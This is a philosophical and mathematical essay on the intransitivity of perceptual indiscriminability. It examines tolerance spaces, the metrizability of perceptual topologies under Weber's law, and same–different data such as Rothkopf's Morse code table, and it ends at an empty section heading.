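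Another objection is that a patch may look different in different comparisons. Frank Jackson, whom Graff follows on this point, noted that the middle patch might look one way beside the first patch and another beside the third. Diana Raffman compares the change in how a borderline colour looks to the switch between seeing a duck and seeing a rabbit in the ambiguous drawing. Such effects do occur. Chuard and Corry describe a uniform grey strip between a lighter strip on its left and a darker one on its right. The left side of the middle strip looks darker than the right side, although they are physically identical.

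Morrison tries to exclude this explanation by imagining a shopper who compares three paint chips in pairs, always in the same light and against the same white background. This removes most changes in conditions, but each chip still has a different neighbour in each comparison, so the example does not rule out the explanation completely. The explanation is strongest when the patches touch.

Graff's argument from position avoids this problem because the observer sees everything at once. She borrows Dummett's example of an observer who cannot distinguish the positions of clock hands less than 90° apart. Three translucent hands point to twelve (red), two (yellow) and four (blue), so neighbours are 60° apart and the outer two are 120° apart. If the red and yellow hands looked to be in the same position, the observer would see a single orange hand there. The yellow and blue hands would likewise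 appear as a single green hand somewhere else, so the yellow hand would look to be in two places. Graff concludes that such an observer is impossible and that, since normal observers would differ only in degree, "looks in the same position as" is transitive for them too.

The clock argument assumes that each hand appears to be in one exact position. If each hand instead appeared to occupy a blurred range, the yellow hand's range could overlap with the red and blue hands' ranges even if those two did not overlap with each other. "Looks the same" would then be intransitive if it meant having overlapping ranges, but transitive if it meant having identical ranges.

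Hellie (2005), in *Noise and perceptual indiscriminability*, reaches a similar conclusion about colours. He argues that noise makes perception represent them inexactly, and that whether transitivity fails depends on what one means by transitivity. Pelling (2008), in *Exactness, inexactness, and the non-transitivity of perceptual indiscriminability*, finds Hellie's case for inexactness inconclusive. He defends intransitivity, with some qualifications, by pointing to experiences that he thinks demonstrate it whether they represent colours exactly or inexactly. If experiences vary in precision, a single point in a geometrical model cannot fully describe an experience. Andrew Lee's *Modeling Mental Qualities* (2021) makes a similar criticism of such models.

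Graff also distinguishes between how something looks and what a person notices. The hour hand of a clock seems still for a minute, but she suggests that its apparent position may change constantly by amounts too small to notice. She compares this to a friend's slightly lightened hair, which may look different straight away even though nobody notices until the friend mentions it.

De Clercq and Horsten find this absurd because it means people lack direct access to whether two things look the same to them. Graff accepts that if people can discriminate only so finely, changes that seem smooth may really look like a series of tiny jumps.

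Signal detection theory offers a possible mechanism for Graff's distinction. Suppose that a single look at A, B and C produces internal values of 0, 0.8 and 1.6, and that the observer answers "different" only if two values are more than 1.47 apart. The observer then answers "same" for A and B and for B and C, but "different" for A and C. The three internal values are all distinct, and equality between them is transitive, so the intransitivity in the answers comes from the cut-off. The theory does not determine whether these internal values are conscious appearances, so it cannot settle the dispute between Graff and her critics.

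Chuard and Corry's own example has a related difficulty. An object changes twice, each time by three quarters of the smallest noticeable amount. They suggest that neither change need have any normal effect on experience, while the total change, one and a half times the smallest noticeable amount, may be noticeable. But if neither change alters the experience at all, the experience should be the same at the end as at the beginning. The example therefore seems to need a weaker sense of "looks the same", such as "not noticeably different".

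In *Intentionalism and intransitivity*, Deutsch (2005) accepts the stronger conclusion that even having the same phenomenal character is not transitive. He argues that this conflicts with some versions of the view that the content of an experience fully determines what it is like.

Williamson's definition of indiscriminability, which Kamberov adopts, concerns only whether a person can activate the relevant kind of knowledge that two things differ, so it does not rely on appearances. A person can know that A differs from C without knowing that A differs from B or that B differs from C, so indiscriminability can be intransitive without contradiction. Farkas, in *Indiscriminability and Sameness of Appearance*, defines a different relation, in which two experiences "fit" if they involve the same phenomenal properties. This relation is transitive by definition because it requires the properties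 to be identical.

Williamson's definition produces intransitive triples only if the words "relevant kind" exclude knowledge gained through certain inferences. *Just noticeable differences* notes that two pitches can be indiscriminable even to someone who knows from beats that they differ. Beats are the pulsing in loudness when two tones of nearly the same frequency sound together. Similarly, anyone who has found that C matches B but not A can infer that A and B are distinct. If such inferences counted as discrimination, finding C would make A and B discriminable, and the triple would no longer be intransitive.

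### Metamers and colour matching

Research on colour matching usually treats matching as transitive. Metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look the same, such as a pure yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green light. In 1853, Hermann Grassmann proposed rules under which such matches behave like equations. Two lights that match the same light also match each other, and adding the same light to both sides of a match, or multiplying both sides by the same factor, preserves the match.

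Lights made of different wavelengths can look the same because the eye reduces the many wavelengths in a light to the responses of three kinds of cone cell. Suppose an eye had only one kind of receptor, which produced a response of 1 for each unit of red light and 2 for each unit of green. Four units of red, two units of green, and a mixture of two red and one green would all produce a response of 4, so the observer could not distinguish them. Adding a unit of green to each would raise all three responses to 6, so the lights would still match. A match in real colour vision requires equality in three responses instead of one, but equality is transitive in either case.

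Kamberov (2024), in *Golyadkin's torment*, says that studies of visual metamers assume this structure and so assume that indiscriminability is transitive. In the supplement to his later paper, he proves more generally that indiscriminability must be transitive if two stimuli are indiscriminable exactly when they have the same features. If A is indiscriminable from B, and B from C, then all three have the same features, so A is indiscriminable from C. A single intransitive triple therefore rules out every model in which matching means having equal features or equal internal responses.

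For actual observers, equal responses are sufficient for a match but not necessary. Lights that produce identical cone responses have d′ = 0, so they match under any criterion, including performance at chance. They also match all the same other lights, which satisfies Goodman's criterion. But lights with slightly different responses also match if the criterion is 75% correct. In the example with one receptor, suppose the observer reaches that criterion only when the responses differ by at least 0.5. Lights with responses of 4 and 4.3 match, and so do lights with responses of 4.3 and 4.6, but lights with responses of 4 and 4.6 do not.

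The difference between responses is a pseudometric on the lights, since it is zero for exact metamers, which are physically different lights. Lights at distance zero are the idealised matches in Grassmann's rules, and lights within a cut-off of 0.5 are the matches that the observer makes in an experiment.

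## From thresholds to a perceptual topology, and whether it is metrizable

Once an experimenter has fixed the observer, the task and the criterion, the data reduce to a list of the pairs of stimuli the observer can tell apart. Kamberov builds a topology from such a list, and question 3 is whether some metric generates it. No metric does for his main example, but one does if the same range of stimuli has no ends. In both cases, a distance with a cut-off describes exactly which pairs the observer cannot tell apart.

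### Tolerance spaces

Indiscriminability is a tolerance relation. It is reflexive, because no stimulus is discriminable from itself, and symmetric, because the order in which a pair is named makes no difference, but it need not be transitive. In 1961, while modelling visual perception, the mathematician Christopher Zeeman coined the term "tolerance space" for a set with such a relation. *Tolerance spaces* (Peters and Wasilewski, 2012) traces the main idea to Poincaré's work on the physical continuum, which Zeeman did not mention.

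Poston's doctoral thesis, *Fuzzy Geometry* (1971), which Zeeman helped to supervise, developed a geometry of these spaces. Poston argued that every sense and every instrument has a limit of discrimination, and gave the example of a row of dots that looks like a line from far enough away. In most of the thesis, he studies the tolerance relation directly, without a topology. In one short section of a later chapter, he asks which familiar topologies a tolerance relation can generate, and calls them "tolerable". Kamberov instead starts with a relation that describes perception and asks what kind of topology it generates.

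### From neighbourhoods to open sets

Kamberov builds the perceptual topology from the phenomenal neighbourhoods d(x) of all stimuli x. Its open sets are the intersections of finitely many neighbourhoods, together with every union of such intersections.

The overlaps can be much smaller than a JND. With k = 0.1, the neighbourhood of 137 runs from about 124.5 to 150.7, and that of 164 from about 149.1 to 180.4. They overlap only between 149.1 and 150.7, a width of about 1.6, while the JND at 150 is 15. An observer who cannot tell 150 from 155 could still find that 150 matches both 137 and 164, while 155 matches only 164. The topology therefore reflects what an ideal observer could establish with any number of comparison stimuli, which is often far more than the observer notices when comparing two stimuli side by side.

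Topologists classify spaces by how well their open sets separate points. A space is T0 if, for any two distinct points x and y, some open set contains one but not the other. It is T1 if, for every such pair, some open set contains x but not y and another contains y but not x. Every metrizable space is T1, because distinct points x and y are a positive distance r apart, and the open ball of radius r/2 around either point excludes the other.

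In a perceptual topology, both conditions can be stated as comparisons with a third stimulus. A neighbourhood d(s) contains x but not y exactly when s matches x but not y. If every neighbourhood that contains x also contains y, the same is true of every intersection of neighbourhoods and every union of those intersections, so no open set contains x but not y. A perceptual topology is therefore T0 exactly when, for any two distinct stimuli, some third stimulus matches only one of them, which is Goodman's criterion for a difference. It is T1 when, for any two distinct stimuli x and y, one stimulus matches x but not y and another matches y but not x.

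### Weber's law on a bounded interval

Kamberov's main example is an interval of intensities from a to b on which Weber's law holds. The neighbourhood d(x) contains every intensity in the interval that is greater than x/w and less than xw. With a = 100, b = 200 and w = 1.1, the neighbourhoods take three forms:

- If x is below 110, d(x) runs from 100 itself to just below 1.1x.
- If x is between 110 and 181.8, d(x) runs from just above x/1.1 to just below 1.1x.
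- If x is above 181.8, d(x) runs from just above x/1.1 to 200 itself.

Kamberov states that the resulting topology is T0 but not T1 and that no pseudometric generates it. The intensities 105 and 107 show why. The neighbourhood of 105 runs from 100 to 115.5, and the neighbourhood of 107 from 100 to 117.7, so every stimulus in the range that matches 105 also matches 107. Every open set that contains 105 therefore contains 107. The converse is false, because the neighbourhood of 116, from about 105.5 to 127.6, is an open set that contains 107 but not 105.

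This rules out a metric, since the space is not T1, and it also rules out a pseudometric. If 105 and 107 were a positive distance apart, some ball around 105 would leave out 107. If they were at distance zero, every ball around 107 would contain 105, and so would the neighbourhood of 116. The topology is still T0, because for any two intensities, some comparison stimulus separates them in at least one direction. For most pairs a suitable one lies above both intensities, and for pairs near 200 it lies below them.

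The problem occurs only in a strip one JND wide at each end. Every open set that contains an intensity below 110 also contains every intensity from there up to 110, and every open set that contains an intensity above 181.8 also contains every intensity from there down to 181.8. Between 110 and 181.8, every intensity has arbitrarily short open intervals around it, as on the ordinary number line.

### What happens without the ends

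To separate 105 from 107 in the missing direction, the observer needs a stimulus that matches 105 but not 107. Any intensity between about 95.5 and 97.3 would work. For example, 96 matches 105 but not 107, because 96 × 1.1 = 105.6. The two intensities are not fully separated only because the range stops at 100.

Suppose instead that the range includes all positive intensities, so that d(x) always runs from x/1.1 to 1.1x. For any two intensities p and q with p < q < 1.21p, the neighbourhood of q/1.1 ends at q and the neighbourhood of 1.1p begins at p, so their overlap is exactly the interval from p to q. For example, the interval from 104 to 106 is the overlap of the neighbourhoods of 96.4 and 114.4, which run from 87.6 to 106 and from 104 to 125.8.

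Every short interval is therefore open. Longer open intervals are unions of short ones, so they are open too. Each neighbourhood is an ordinary open interval, so the construction adds no open sets beyond the usual ones. The perceptual topology on the half-line is thus the usual topology of the positive numbers, which both |x − y| and |log x − log y| generate. Poston observes the same for the whole number line, where two numbers match if they are less than 1 apart.

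Cutting an interval out of a metrizable half-line can make it non-metrizable because the construction builds the interval's open sets afresh, using only comparison stimuli from within the interval. Losing the stimuli below 100 affects how well the construction separates those above. If the interval inherited its open sets from the half-line instead, it would stay metrizable. Poston noted that part of a tolerable space need not be tolerable. He also conjectured, without proof, that no tolerance relation generates the usual topology of an interval that includes both its ends, and he identified the asymmetry at the ends as the obstacle.

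After presenting his examples, Kamberov writes that he is not aware of any perceptual topologies that are metric, but three examples in his own supplement have metrizable topologies. Two of them apply Weber's law to all positive intensities, and their topology is the usual one. The third uses the whole number line, with Weber's law on each side of zero and zero matching only itself. Its topology consists of two ordinary half-lines and a separate point. One suitable metric is the logarithmic distance within each half-line, capped at 1, with a distance of 1 between points in different pieces. Kamberov uses these examples for other purposes and may not consider them biologically plausible.

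In another example, Kamberov splits an interval at some intensity and stipulates that no stimulus on one side matches any on the other, however close the two are. This creates two new ends at the split. If the range from 100 to 200 is split at 150, T1 fails in four strips, from 100 to 110, from 136.4 to 150, from 150 to 165 and from 181.8 to 200.

### Whether the ends are real

The range of stimuli in an experiment often depends on the equipment or on how long the experimenter is willing to continue. So if adding a stimulus at 96 changes the topology, the topology reflects the choice of stimuli as much as the observer's perception.

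Some stimulus ranges do have a real end, however. Suppose that tones with intensities up to 1 are inaudible, and that the observer can tell a tone from silence only once its intensity reaches 1.1. A tone of 1.05 then matches silence. Everything that matches silence also matches this tone, but a tone of 1.12 matches the 1.05 tone and not silence. Silence and the 1.05 tone therefore behave like 105 and 107, and there is no quieter stimulus to separate them. Kamberov's conclusion thus applies to an idealised sense with an absolute threshold, although the failure affects only stimuli within about one JND of that threshold.

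Other perceptual dimensions have no ends. The tilt of a line repeats every 180°, and hues form a circle. If two tilts match when they differ by less than 5°, the overlaps of neighbourhoods include every short range of tilts, so the perceptual topology is the usual topology of a circle.

When stimuli vary in two ways, the result depends on the shape of the boundary. Poston points out that a half-plane, including its straight edge, is tolerable with a natural tolerance relation. Suppose both properties are measured in JNDs, and two stimuli match if the straight-line distance between them is less than 1. Suppose also that one stimulus lies on the edge and a second lies 0.1 directly inside it. A third stimulus, on the edge and 0.999 from the first, matches the first but not the second, which is about 1.004 from it. A stimulus to the side can therefore distinguish the first two, even though there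 are no stimuli beyond the edge to do so.

This does not work at the corner of a square. Every stimulus less than 1 from the corner (0, 0) is also less than 1 from (0.1, 0.1), because all the available stimuli lie above and to the right of the corner. But the stimulus (0.75, 0.75) is about 0.92 from (0.1, 0.1) and 1.06 from the corner, so it matches only (0.1, 0.1). The topology is therefore not T1, so again no metric generates it, even though ordinary Euclidean distance determines the matches.

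### How much depends on the borderline

The topology also depends on whether two intensities exactly one JND apart match, which no experiment could settle. In Kamberov's formula, they do not. If they did, the neighbourhood of 136.36… (150 divided by 1.1) on the half-line would include its upper end, 150, and the neighbourhood of 165 would include its lower end, also 150. The two neighbourhoods would overlap only at 150. The same construction works for every other intensity, so every intensity would form an open set by itself.

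A topology in which every single point is an open set is called discrete, and its points are called isolated. Changing one borderline answer from "different" to "same" thus replaces the ordinary continuum of intensities with a collection of isolated points. Since accuracy changes smoothly around the threshold, no finite number of trials could determine which version is correct. Both versions are metrizable on the half-line, but on the interval from 100 to 200 neither is T1, because every stimulus that matches 105 also matches 107.

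The size of the JND, however, may not affect the topology. The overlaps of neighbourhoods on the half-line produce every short interval whether w is 1.1 or 1.5. An observer who notices an increase of 10% and one who needs an increase of 50% therefore have the same perceptual topology, even though the first can distinguish many stimuli that the second cannot.

### A scale with eleven levels

A finite example avoids the question of borderlines. Suppose a stimulus has levels from 0 to 10 and the observer cannot tell apart levels that differ by 2 or less. Level 5 is the only one that matches both 3 and 7, so the overlap of d(3) and d(7) contains only 5. Because there are finitely many levels, each level has a smallest open set that contains it, which is the overlap of all the neighbourhoods that include it.

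| Level | Phenomenal neighbourhood | Smallest open set containing the level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 |
| 8 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 8 |
| 9 | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 8, 9 |
| 10 | 8, 9, 10 | 8, 9, 10 |

Levels 2 to 8 are isolated, so the topology is almost discrete, although the observer cannot tell any level from its immediate neighbours. Levels 0, 1, 9 and 10 make it non-metrizable. For example, every open set that contains 0 also contains 1, but the open set {1, 2} does not contain 0.

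A finite space is metrizable only if it is discrete, because if r is the smallest positive distance between its points, the open ball of radius r around any point contains only that point. Suppose the eleven levels formed a ring, like steps around a circle of hues, with level 10 next to level 0. Each level would then be the only one that matched both the level two steps before it and the level two steps after it. Every level would therefore be isolated, making the topology discrete and so metrizable.

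A digital image has a fixed number of pixels, each typically with 256 levels, so the number of possible images of a given size is finite. Their perceptual topology is therefore metrizable only if it is discrete, meaning that every image is isolated. Kamberov argues that biologically plausible perceptual topologies are not discrete, because people make finite observations with limited information and computing power. If he is right, the perceptual topology of digital images is not metrizable.

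But the limits he describes do not establish that premise. They make it unlikely that every stimulus matches only itself, yet the topology can be discrete even when stimuli match others. On the ring, for example, every level matches four others and the topology is discrete. An image is isolated if some finite set of comparison images together uniquely identifies it, even if thousands of other images are indiscriminable from it in a direct comparison.

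Suppose an artificial observer sees two greyscale images as matching if and only if no pixel differs by more than 2 levels, which means their ℓ∞ distance is at most 2. Take a completely black image and a second image that is black except for one pixel at level 1. Every image that matches the black one has all its pixels at levels 0, 1 or 2, so it also matches the second image. But an image with that same pixel at level 3 and the rest black matches only the second image. The perceptual topology is therefore not metrizable, even though a metric with a cut-off defines the observer completely. Finding that people's perceptual topology is not metrizable could not, by itself, count against a model of this kind.

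### When matching is transitive

If indiscriminability is transitive, the phenomenal neighbourhoods divide the stimuli into separate groups, and two stimuli are indiscriminable exactly when they belong to the same group. The open sets are the unions of these groups.

Kamberov notes that the function assigning distance 0 to matching pairs and 1 to all other pairs then generates the topology. If every group contains only one stimulus, the function is a metric and the topology is discrete. If some group contains more than one, the function is only a pseudometric, and the space isn't even T0, because every open set contains either all the members of a group or none.

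The eye with one kind of receptor is an example if lights match only when they produce exactly the same response. Four units of red and two units of green both produce a response of 4, so they belong to the same group. A light with a response of 4.001 belongs to a different group, and the topology separates it from them just as completely as it separates a light with a response of 400. The topology is pseudometric, but it doesn't capture how similar lights with responses of 4 and 4.001 look.

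Transitivity is sufficient for a pseudometric but not necessary. On the half-line, for example, matching is intransitive but the topology is metrizable. Without further assumptions about the range of stimuli, we therefore cannot conclude that the perceptual topology is not metric just because indiscriminability is not transitive.

### A distance with a cut-off always exists

Question 2 asks whether being indiscriminable is the same as being within a threshold distance. For any single tolerance relation, some metric makes the answer yes. Define the distance between x and y as follows:

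- 0 if x and y are the same stimulus,
- 1 if they are different but indiscriminable,
- 2 if the observer can tell them apart.

The distance is zero only between identical stimuli, and it is symmetric because the relation is. The triangle inequality also holds. If y is distinct from both x and z, the distances from x to y and from y to z are each at least 1, so their sum is at least 2, which is the largest distance possible between x and z. If y is the same as x or z, the sum equals the distance from x to z. Two stimuli are indiscriminable exactly when their distance is at most 1.

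In the earlier example of 100, 108 and 116, the two neighbouring pairs are at distance 1 and the outer pair is at distance 2. The intransitivity of matching rules out a distance of zero between matching stimuli, but these distances satisfy the triangle inequality because 2 ≤ 1 + 1.

Since this works for every tolerance relation, a table of yes-or-no answers about which pairs are indiscriminable cannot refute the claim that some distance with a cut-off describes them. The same holds if a second criterion is added. If some pairs are indiscriminable at 75% correct and further pairs only at 90%, one can assign distance 1 to the first group, 1.5 to the second and 2 to all other pairs, and use a different cut-off for each criterion. To refute a distance model, an experimenter would need to find asymmetric answers or test a particular distance, such as an ℓp norm on pixels.

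The same generality makes the 0–1–2 metric useless for prediction, because the metric only records the observer's answers and gives no information about untested pairs. A good perceptual distance must also use some measurable property of the stimuli to assign values to new pairs.

Under Weber's law, the familiar logarithmic distance does this with a single cut-off, log 1.1 ≈ 0.095, both on the half-line and on the interval from 100 to 200. So in Kamberov's main example, the answer to question 2 is yes, but the answer to question 3 is no.

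In his earlier report, Kamberov claims that a tolerance based on a distance cannot produce the topology of Weber's law. He follows Zeeman in defining such a tolerance as a distance with a fixed cut-off. The claim is correct for the physical difference |x − y|, since a cut-off of 10 that suits an intensity of 100 would be far too small at 1,000. But it is not true of every distance, because the logarithmic distance produces exactly his neighbourhoods and therefore his topology.

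Kamberov instead proposes a "contrast", the difference between two intensities divided by the smaller one, with k as the cut-off. This is equivalent to using the logarithmic distance with a cut-off of log(1 + k), because two intensities with contrast c have a ratio of 1 + c and a logarithmic distance of log(1 + c). The contrast itself is not a metric because it violates the triangle inequality. The contrast between 100 and 121 is 0.21, but the two steps through 110 have contrasts of 0.1 each, which add up to only 0.2.

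Kamberov also describes neighbourhoods with less regular shapes. He cites reports that people see infrared light with a wavelength just above 1,040 nanometres as the colour of light with roughly half that wavelength. Such light could match a green light while many wavelengths between the two match neither. This counts against using the difference in wavelength as the distance, since no cut-off on it could describe these matches. A distance between the perceived colours might describe them, and the 0–1–2 metric certainly would.

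### Counting indiscriminable steps

Kamberov defines a metric that lies between these extremes. He treats each stimulus as a point in a network and links any two that are indiscriminable. The graph distance between two stimuli is the smallest number of links from one to the other, or infinity if no chain connects them. Poston had studied the same quantity under the name "hop metric".

With w = 1.1, it takes eight steps to get from 100 to 200. Each step must multiply the intensity by less than 1.1, and seven steps of 1.1 would reach only about 194.9. Eight steps that each multiply the intensity by about 1.0905 reach 200, passing through roughly 109.1, 118.9, 129.7, 141.4, 154.2, 168.2 and 183.4.

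To avoid infinite values, Kamberov converts a distance of n steps into n/(1 + n) and assigns the value 1 to stimuli that no chain connects. The distance from 100 to 200 becomes 8/9, or about 0.89, and indiscriminable stimuli are always 1/2 apart. The converted distance still obeys the triangle inequality, because

(m + n)/(1 + m + n) = m/(1 + m + n) + n/(1 + m + n) ≤ m/(1 + m) + n/(1 + n).

The conversion compresses large distances. Eighty steps become about 0.99, only a tenth more than eight steps.

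Unlike the perceptual topology, the number of steps depends on the size of the JND. Under Weber's law, it equals the logarithmic distance measured in JNDs, rounded up to the next whole number, so 7.27 becomes 8 here. If w were 1.5, the same distance would take only two steps. Poston points out that, similarly, if points in ordinary space match when they are less than 1 apart, the number of steps between two points is the straight-line distance rounded up. Rounding loses differences smaller than one step, so 101 and 109 are both one step from 100.

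The count also depends on which stimuli are available. Going from 100 to 120 takes two steps if every intermediate intensity exists, for example through 109.5. It takes three if the only stimuli are 100, 105, 113 and 120. If the only stimuli are 100 and 120, no chain connects them and their converted distance is 1.

This metric doesn't generate the perceptual topology of the bounded interval. The open ball of radius 1/2 around 100 contains only 100, because every other stimulus is at least 1/2 away. The same is true of every other intensity, so the metric generates the discrete topology. In the perceptual topology, every open set that contains 100 also contains everything up to 110. Kamberov says without qualification that his metric does not generate the perceptual topology, but this again assumes that the perceptual topology is not discrete. That assumption fails for the ring of eleven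 levels, where the perceptual topology is discrete and the metric generates it.

Kamberov also states that, when chains connect all the stimuli, the converted distance between any two is 0 or 1/2. This is wrong, as the eight steps from 100 to 200 show. It would hold only if every pair were directly indiscriminable.

### What "discrete" and "manifold" mean here

A topology is discrete when every stimulus forms an open set by itself. This differs from the ordinary sense of "discrete", which suggests that perception moves in separate steps or that stimuli are clearly distinct. The ring of eleven levels has a discrete topology even though the observer confuses neighbouring levels. If perception moved in steps, with several stimuli in each group that look exactly alike, the topology would not be discrete.

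For digital images, every metric generates the discrete topology, whether it is ℓ2, ℓ∞ or a distance that matches human judgments perfectly. Comparing their topologies with the perceptual one therefore gives no reason to prefer one metric to another, even though the metrics can differ completely on which of two images is closer to a third.

A discrete space is formally a manifold of dimension zero, and Kamberov uses the phrase "discrete manifold" for the case in which every stimulus matches only itself. Such a space has no continuous paths between different points, so distance can't be measured along a shortest path. The half-line with Weber's law and the circle of tilts are both ordinary one-dimensional manifolds. The interval from 100 to 200 is not a manifold in Kamberov's topology, because every manifold is T1 and this topology is not. With its usual topology, the interval would be a manifold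 except at its two endpoints, where it looks like half of a line.

In his earlier report, Kamberov called it an open question whether a perceptual topology is always a manifold topology. The later paper says that it rarely is. His examples include both manifold and non-manifold topologies, but which one results depends largely on whether the range of stimuli has ends. The examples therefore don't support a claim about how often either occurs in perception.

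The failure in his main example also does not prevent researchers from using a manifold as a model. A colour scientist can place colours in a smooth space, measure distances along shortest paths and treat colours within some cut-off as indiscriminable. The resulting neighbourhoods may generate a non-metrizable topology at the edge of the range of colours, but this would not make any of the predicted matches wrong. The model would be wrong if those matches were wrong, or if large differences between colours did not equal the lengths of the shortest paths.

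## Same–different judgments and the distances that can be built from them

Any list of indiscriminable pairs can be described by a metric with a cut-off, where pairs closer than the cut-off are indiscriminable, as long as the order of the two stimuli makes no difference, though in experiments it often does.

In a same–different experiment, people judge whether pairs of stimuli are the same, and the experimenter records how often they call each pair different. The results form a table with a row for each stimulus presented first and a column for each stimulus presented second. The psychologist Ernst Rothkopf published a much-used table of this kind in 1957. According to R Documentation's *Rothkopf's Morse Code Data*, 598 people who did not know Morse code judged pairs of the 36 signals for letters and digits, played about 1.4 seconds apart. Roughly 150 people judged each pair.

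The table below gives the percentage of people who answered "different" for four of the digits. In Morse code, 6 is a dash followed by four dots, and each digit from 7 to 9 has one more dash and one fewer dot than the digit before it.

| First signal | Then 6 | Then 7 | Then 8 | Then 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 31% | 86% | 95% |
| 7 | 39% | 15% | 30% | 80% |
| 8 | 70% | 40% | 11% | 39% |
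| 9 | 89% | 58% | 44% | 9% |

Ünlü, Kiefer and Dzhafarov (2009), in *Fechnerian Scaling in R*, list several ways in which such data fail to be a metric. People sometimes call a signal different from itself, and how often they do so varies by signal, from 6% of the time for the digit 0 to 16% for the digit 1. Order also matters, since people called 4 and 5 different 58% of the time when 4 came first but only 31% when 5 came first. The triangle inequality fails too. In the table above, people called 6 followed by 8 different 86% of the time, but the percentages for 6 followed by 7 and 7 followed by 8 add up to only 61%.

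With about 150 answers per pair, the gap between 58% and 31% is nearly five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The gap between 16% and 6% is almost three standard errors, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because 1 and 0 are at opposite extremes of the ten signals for which Ünlü and colleagues print figures.

These results contradict the earlier signal detection model of same–different answers, which predicts the same error rate for every identical pair and the same answers whichever signal comes first. Extra noise for some signals could explain the unequal error rates, and a change in the memory of the first signal during the pause could explain why order matters.

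Researchers often remove both effects before they look for a distance. In multidimensional scaling, which places stimuli in a space so that more dissimilar pairs lie further apart, they average the results for the two orders of each pair and give all identical pairs the same value. Ünlü and colleagues point out that the method requires this step, because no transformation of a distance can produce different values for the two orders.

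### Position as part of the stimulus

Suppose two signals count as discriminable if people call them different more than half the time. Then 4 and 5 are discriminable when 4 comes first and indiscriminable when 5 comes first. No distance with a cut-off can reproduce this, because distances are symmetric. Tolerance relations must also be symmetric, so indiscriminability isn't one here, and Kamberov's construction does not apply to it directly.

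Dzhafarov and Colonius (2021), in *Fechnerian Scaling*, avoid the problem by making position part of the stimulus. They treat a 4 in the first position and a 4 in the second position as two stimuli in different "observation areas". Two pictures side by side would likewise belong to a left and a right area. Rothkopf's experiment then has 72 stimuli instead of 36, and people always compare a first stimulus with a second one.

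The two orders of 4 and 5 are now different pairs, so they can have different distances. For example, the 0–1–2 metric assigns 2 to 4-then-5 and 1 to 5-then-4. A metric with a cut-off can therefore describe the answers, but only by placing the same signal at two points.

### Regular minimality

Dzhafarov and Colonius also replace the cut-off with a best match. For each first stimulus, they look along its row for the second stimulus that people least often call different from it. Psychophysicists call this match the point of subjective equality. A table satisfies regular minimality if every row and every column has a single smallest entry and the matches are mutual, so that the smallest entry in a row is also the smallest in its column.

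In the table of four digits, each signal's best match is itself. This need not be so, as an invented table from Ünlü and colleagues shows:

| First stimulus | Then P | Then Q | Then R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| R | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

P in the first position matches Q in the second, and Q in the first position matches R in the second, but P followed by R gets 0.5 and is not a match. This does not show that matching is intransitive, because Q is in the second position in one match and in the first position in the other.

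A proper chain of matches has to keep each stimulus in the same position, first or second. Suppose A in the first position matches B in the second, and this same B matches C in the first. B has only one best match among the first stimuli, so C must be A, and the next link leads back to B. A chain of any length therefore alternates between A and B, so it can never end at a stimulus that fails to match the one it started from.

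With three positions, matching can be intransitive even if regular minimality holds for each pair of positions. Suppose every best match is unique and mutual, and the matching value is one unit larger going from position 1 to position 2, from position 2 to position 3, and from position 3 back to position 1. Then 10 in position 1 matches 11 in position 2, which matches 12 in position 3, but 12 in position 3 matches 13 in position 1, not 10.

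This notion of matching differs from the one in the philosophical arguments for intransitivity, where a whole range of stimuli can match a given one. Dzhafarov and Perry (2014), in *Perceptual matching and sorites*, accept that intransitive chains are easy to construct if two stimuli "match" whenever people detect a difference between them less often than some chosen rate. They consider such a rate arbitrary and compare the argument to calling numerical equality intransitive because approximate equality is. They add that Luce, whose coffee example introduced semiorders, later defined them by a chosen probability level instead of by stimuli that nobody can tell apart.

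So both sides can be right. The intensities 100, 108 and 116 form an intransitive triple at 75% correct, but each may have exactly one best match. Kamberov's phenomenal neighbourhoods depend on the broader relation.

### The matching experiments

Dzhafarov and Perry tested whether best matches form consistent chains. Ideally, an observer would adjust one stimulus to match another many times, and the average setting would become the target for the next series. But collecting each average takes a long time, and the observer's perception might change in between, so Dzhafarov and Perry used "ping-pong" matching, in which each single setting becomes the next target. The observer adjusts the left stimulus to match the right one, then the right one to match the new left one, and so on.

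If matches are mutual, successive settings on the same side differ only by random errors, equally likely in either direction; otherwise, the settings drift. In the example with three positions, the value would grow by three units in every round. Earlier experiments with two positions used dots inside circles, flower-like shapes and line lengths, and typical results showed no drift.

The 2014 experiment used three circles arranged in a triangle. Each circle had a fixed dot at its centre and a second dot that the participant could move with a trackball. In each trial, the computer shifted the movable dot in one circle by a random amount, and the participant moved it until its position matched that of the movable dot in another circle. The next trial used the new position as its target. Three people, including Perry, completed ten sessions going clockwise around the circles and ten going anticlockwise.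 This gave 720 differences between successive settings for each circle and direction.

The researchers checked the horizontal and vertical positions separately, with three statistical tests for each. Of the 108 tests, two were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about five, and none were significant at the 1% level. Most average shifts were only a few seconds of arc, compared with about 62 for one pixel on the screen. The researchers estimated that the tests would almost certainly have detected a steady shift of one pixel per round, and that even the weakest test had a more than 50% chance of detecting a shift of half a pixel per round.

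Dzhafarov and Perry say that no experiment can prove that intransitive chains do not exist, since the shifts might be tiny or often change direction. They claim only that nobody has empirical evidence for such chains when matches are computed in the standard way.

A more basic limitation is that the experiment cannot show that only one stimulus matches each target. Its results support mutual and consistent matches, but the analysis defines a match as the centre of the settings, and a distribution has only one centre. Suppose an observer cannot distinguish positions less than 3 pixels apart and stops at random anywhere within 3 pixels of the target. The settings would average to the target without drifting, so this observer would pass every test. Yet three dots spaced 2 pixels apart would form an intransitive triple, because the observer could tell only the outer two apart.

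Dzhafarov and Perry also defend uniqueness against the objection that it seems unrealistic for the rate of "different" answers to start rising as soon as a stimulus moves away from the best match. They argue that if the rate were flat over some interval, it would start to rise just as abruptly at the ends of that interval. This is a good reason not to dismiss a unique best match, but it isn't evidence for one.

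A best match may also fail to look the same as its target. *What Fechner could not do*, a study of perceived brightness, points out that matching requires people to make the difference between two stimuli as small as possible. They may still insist that the matched stimuli do not look identical, for example because one seems to lie behind a transparent layer. Similarly, if the smallest entry in a row of a same–different table were 0.6, people would usually call that stimulus different from even its best match.

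### Doubts about regular minimality

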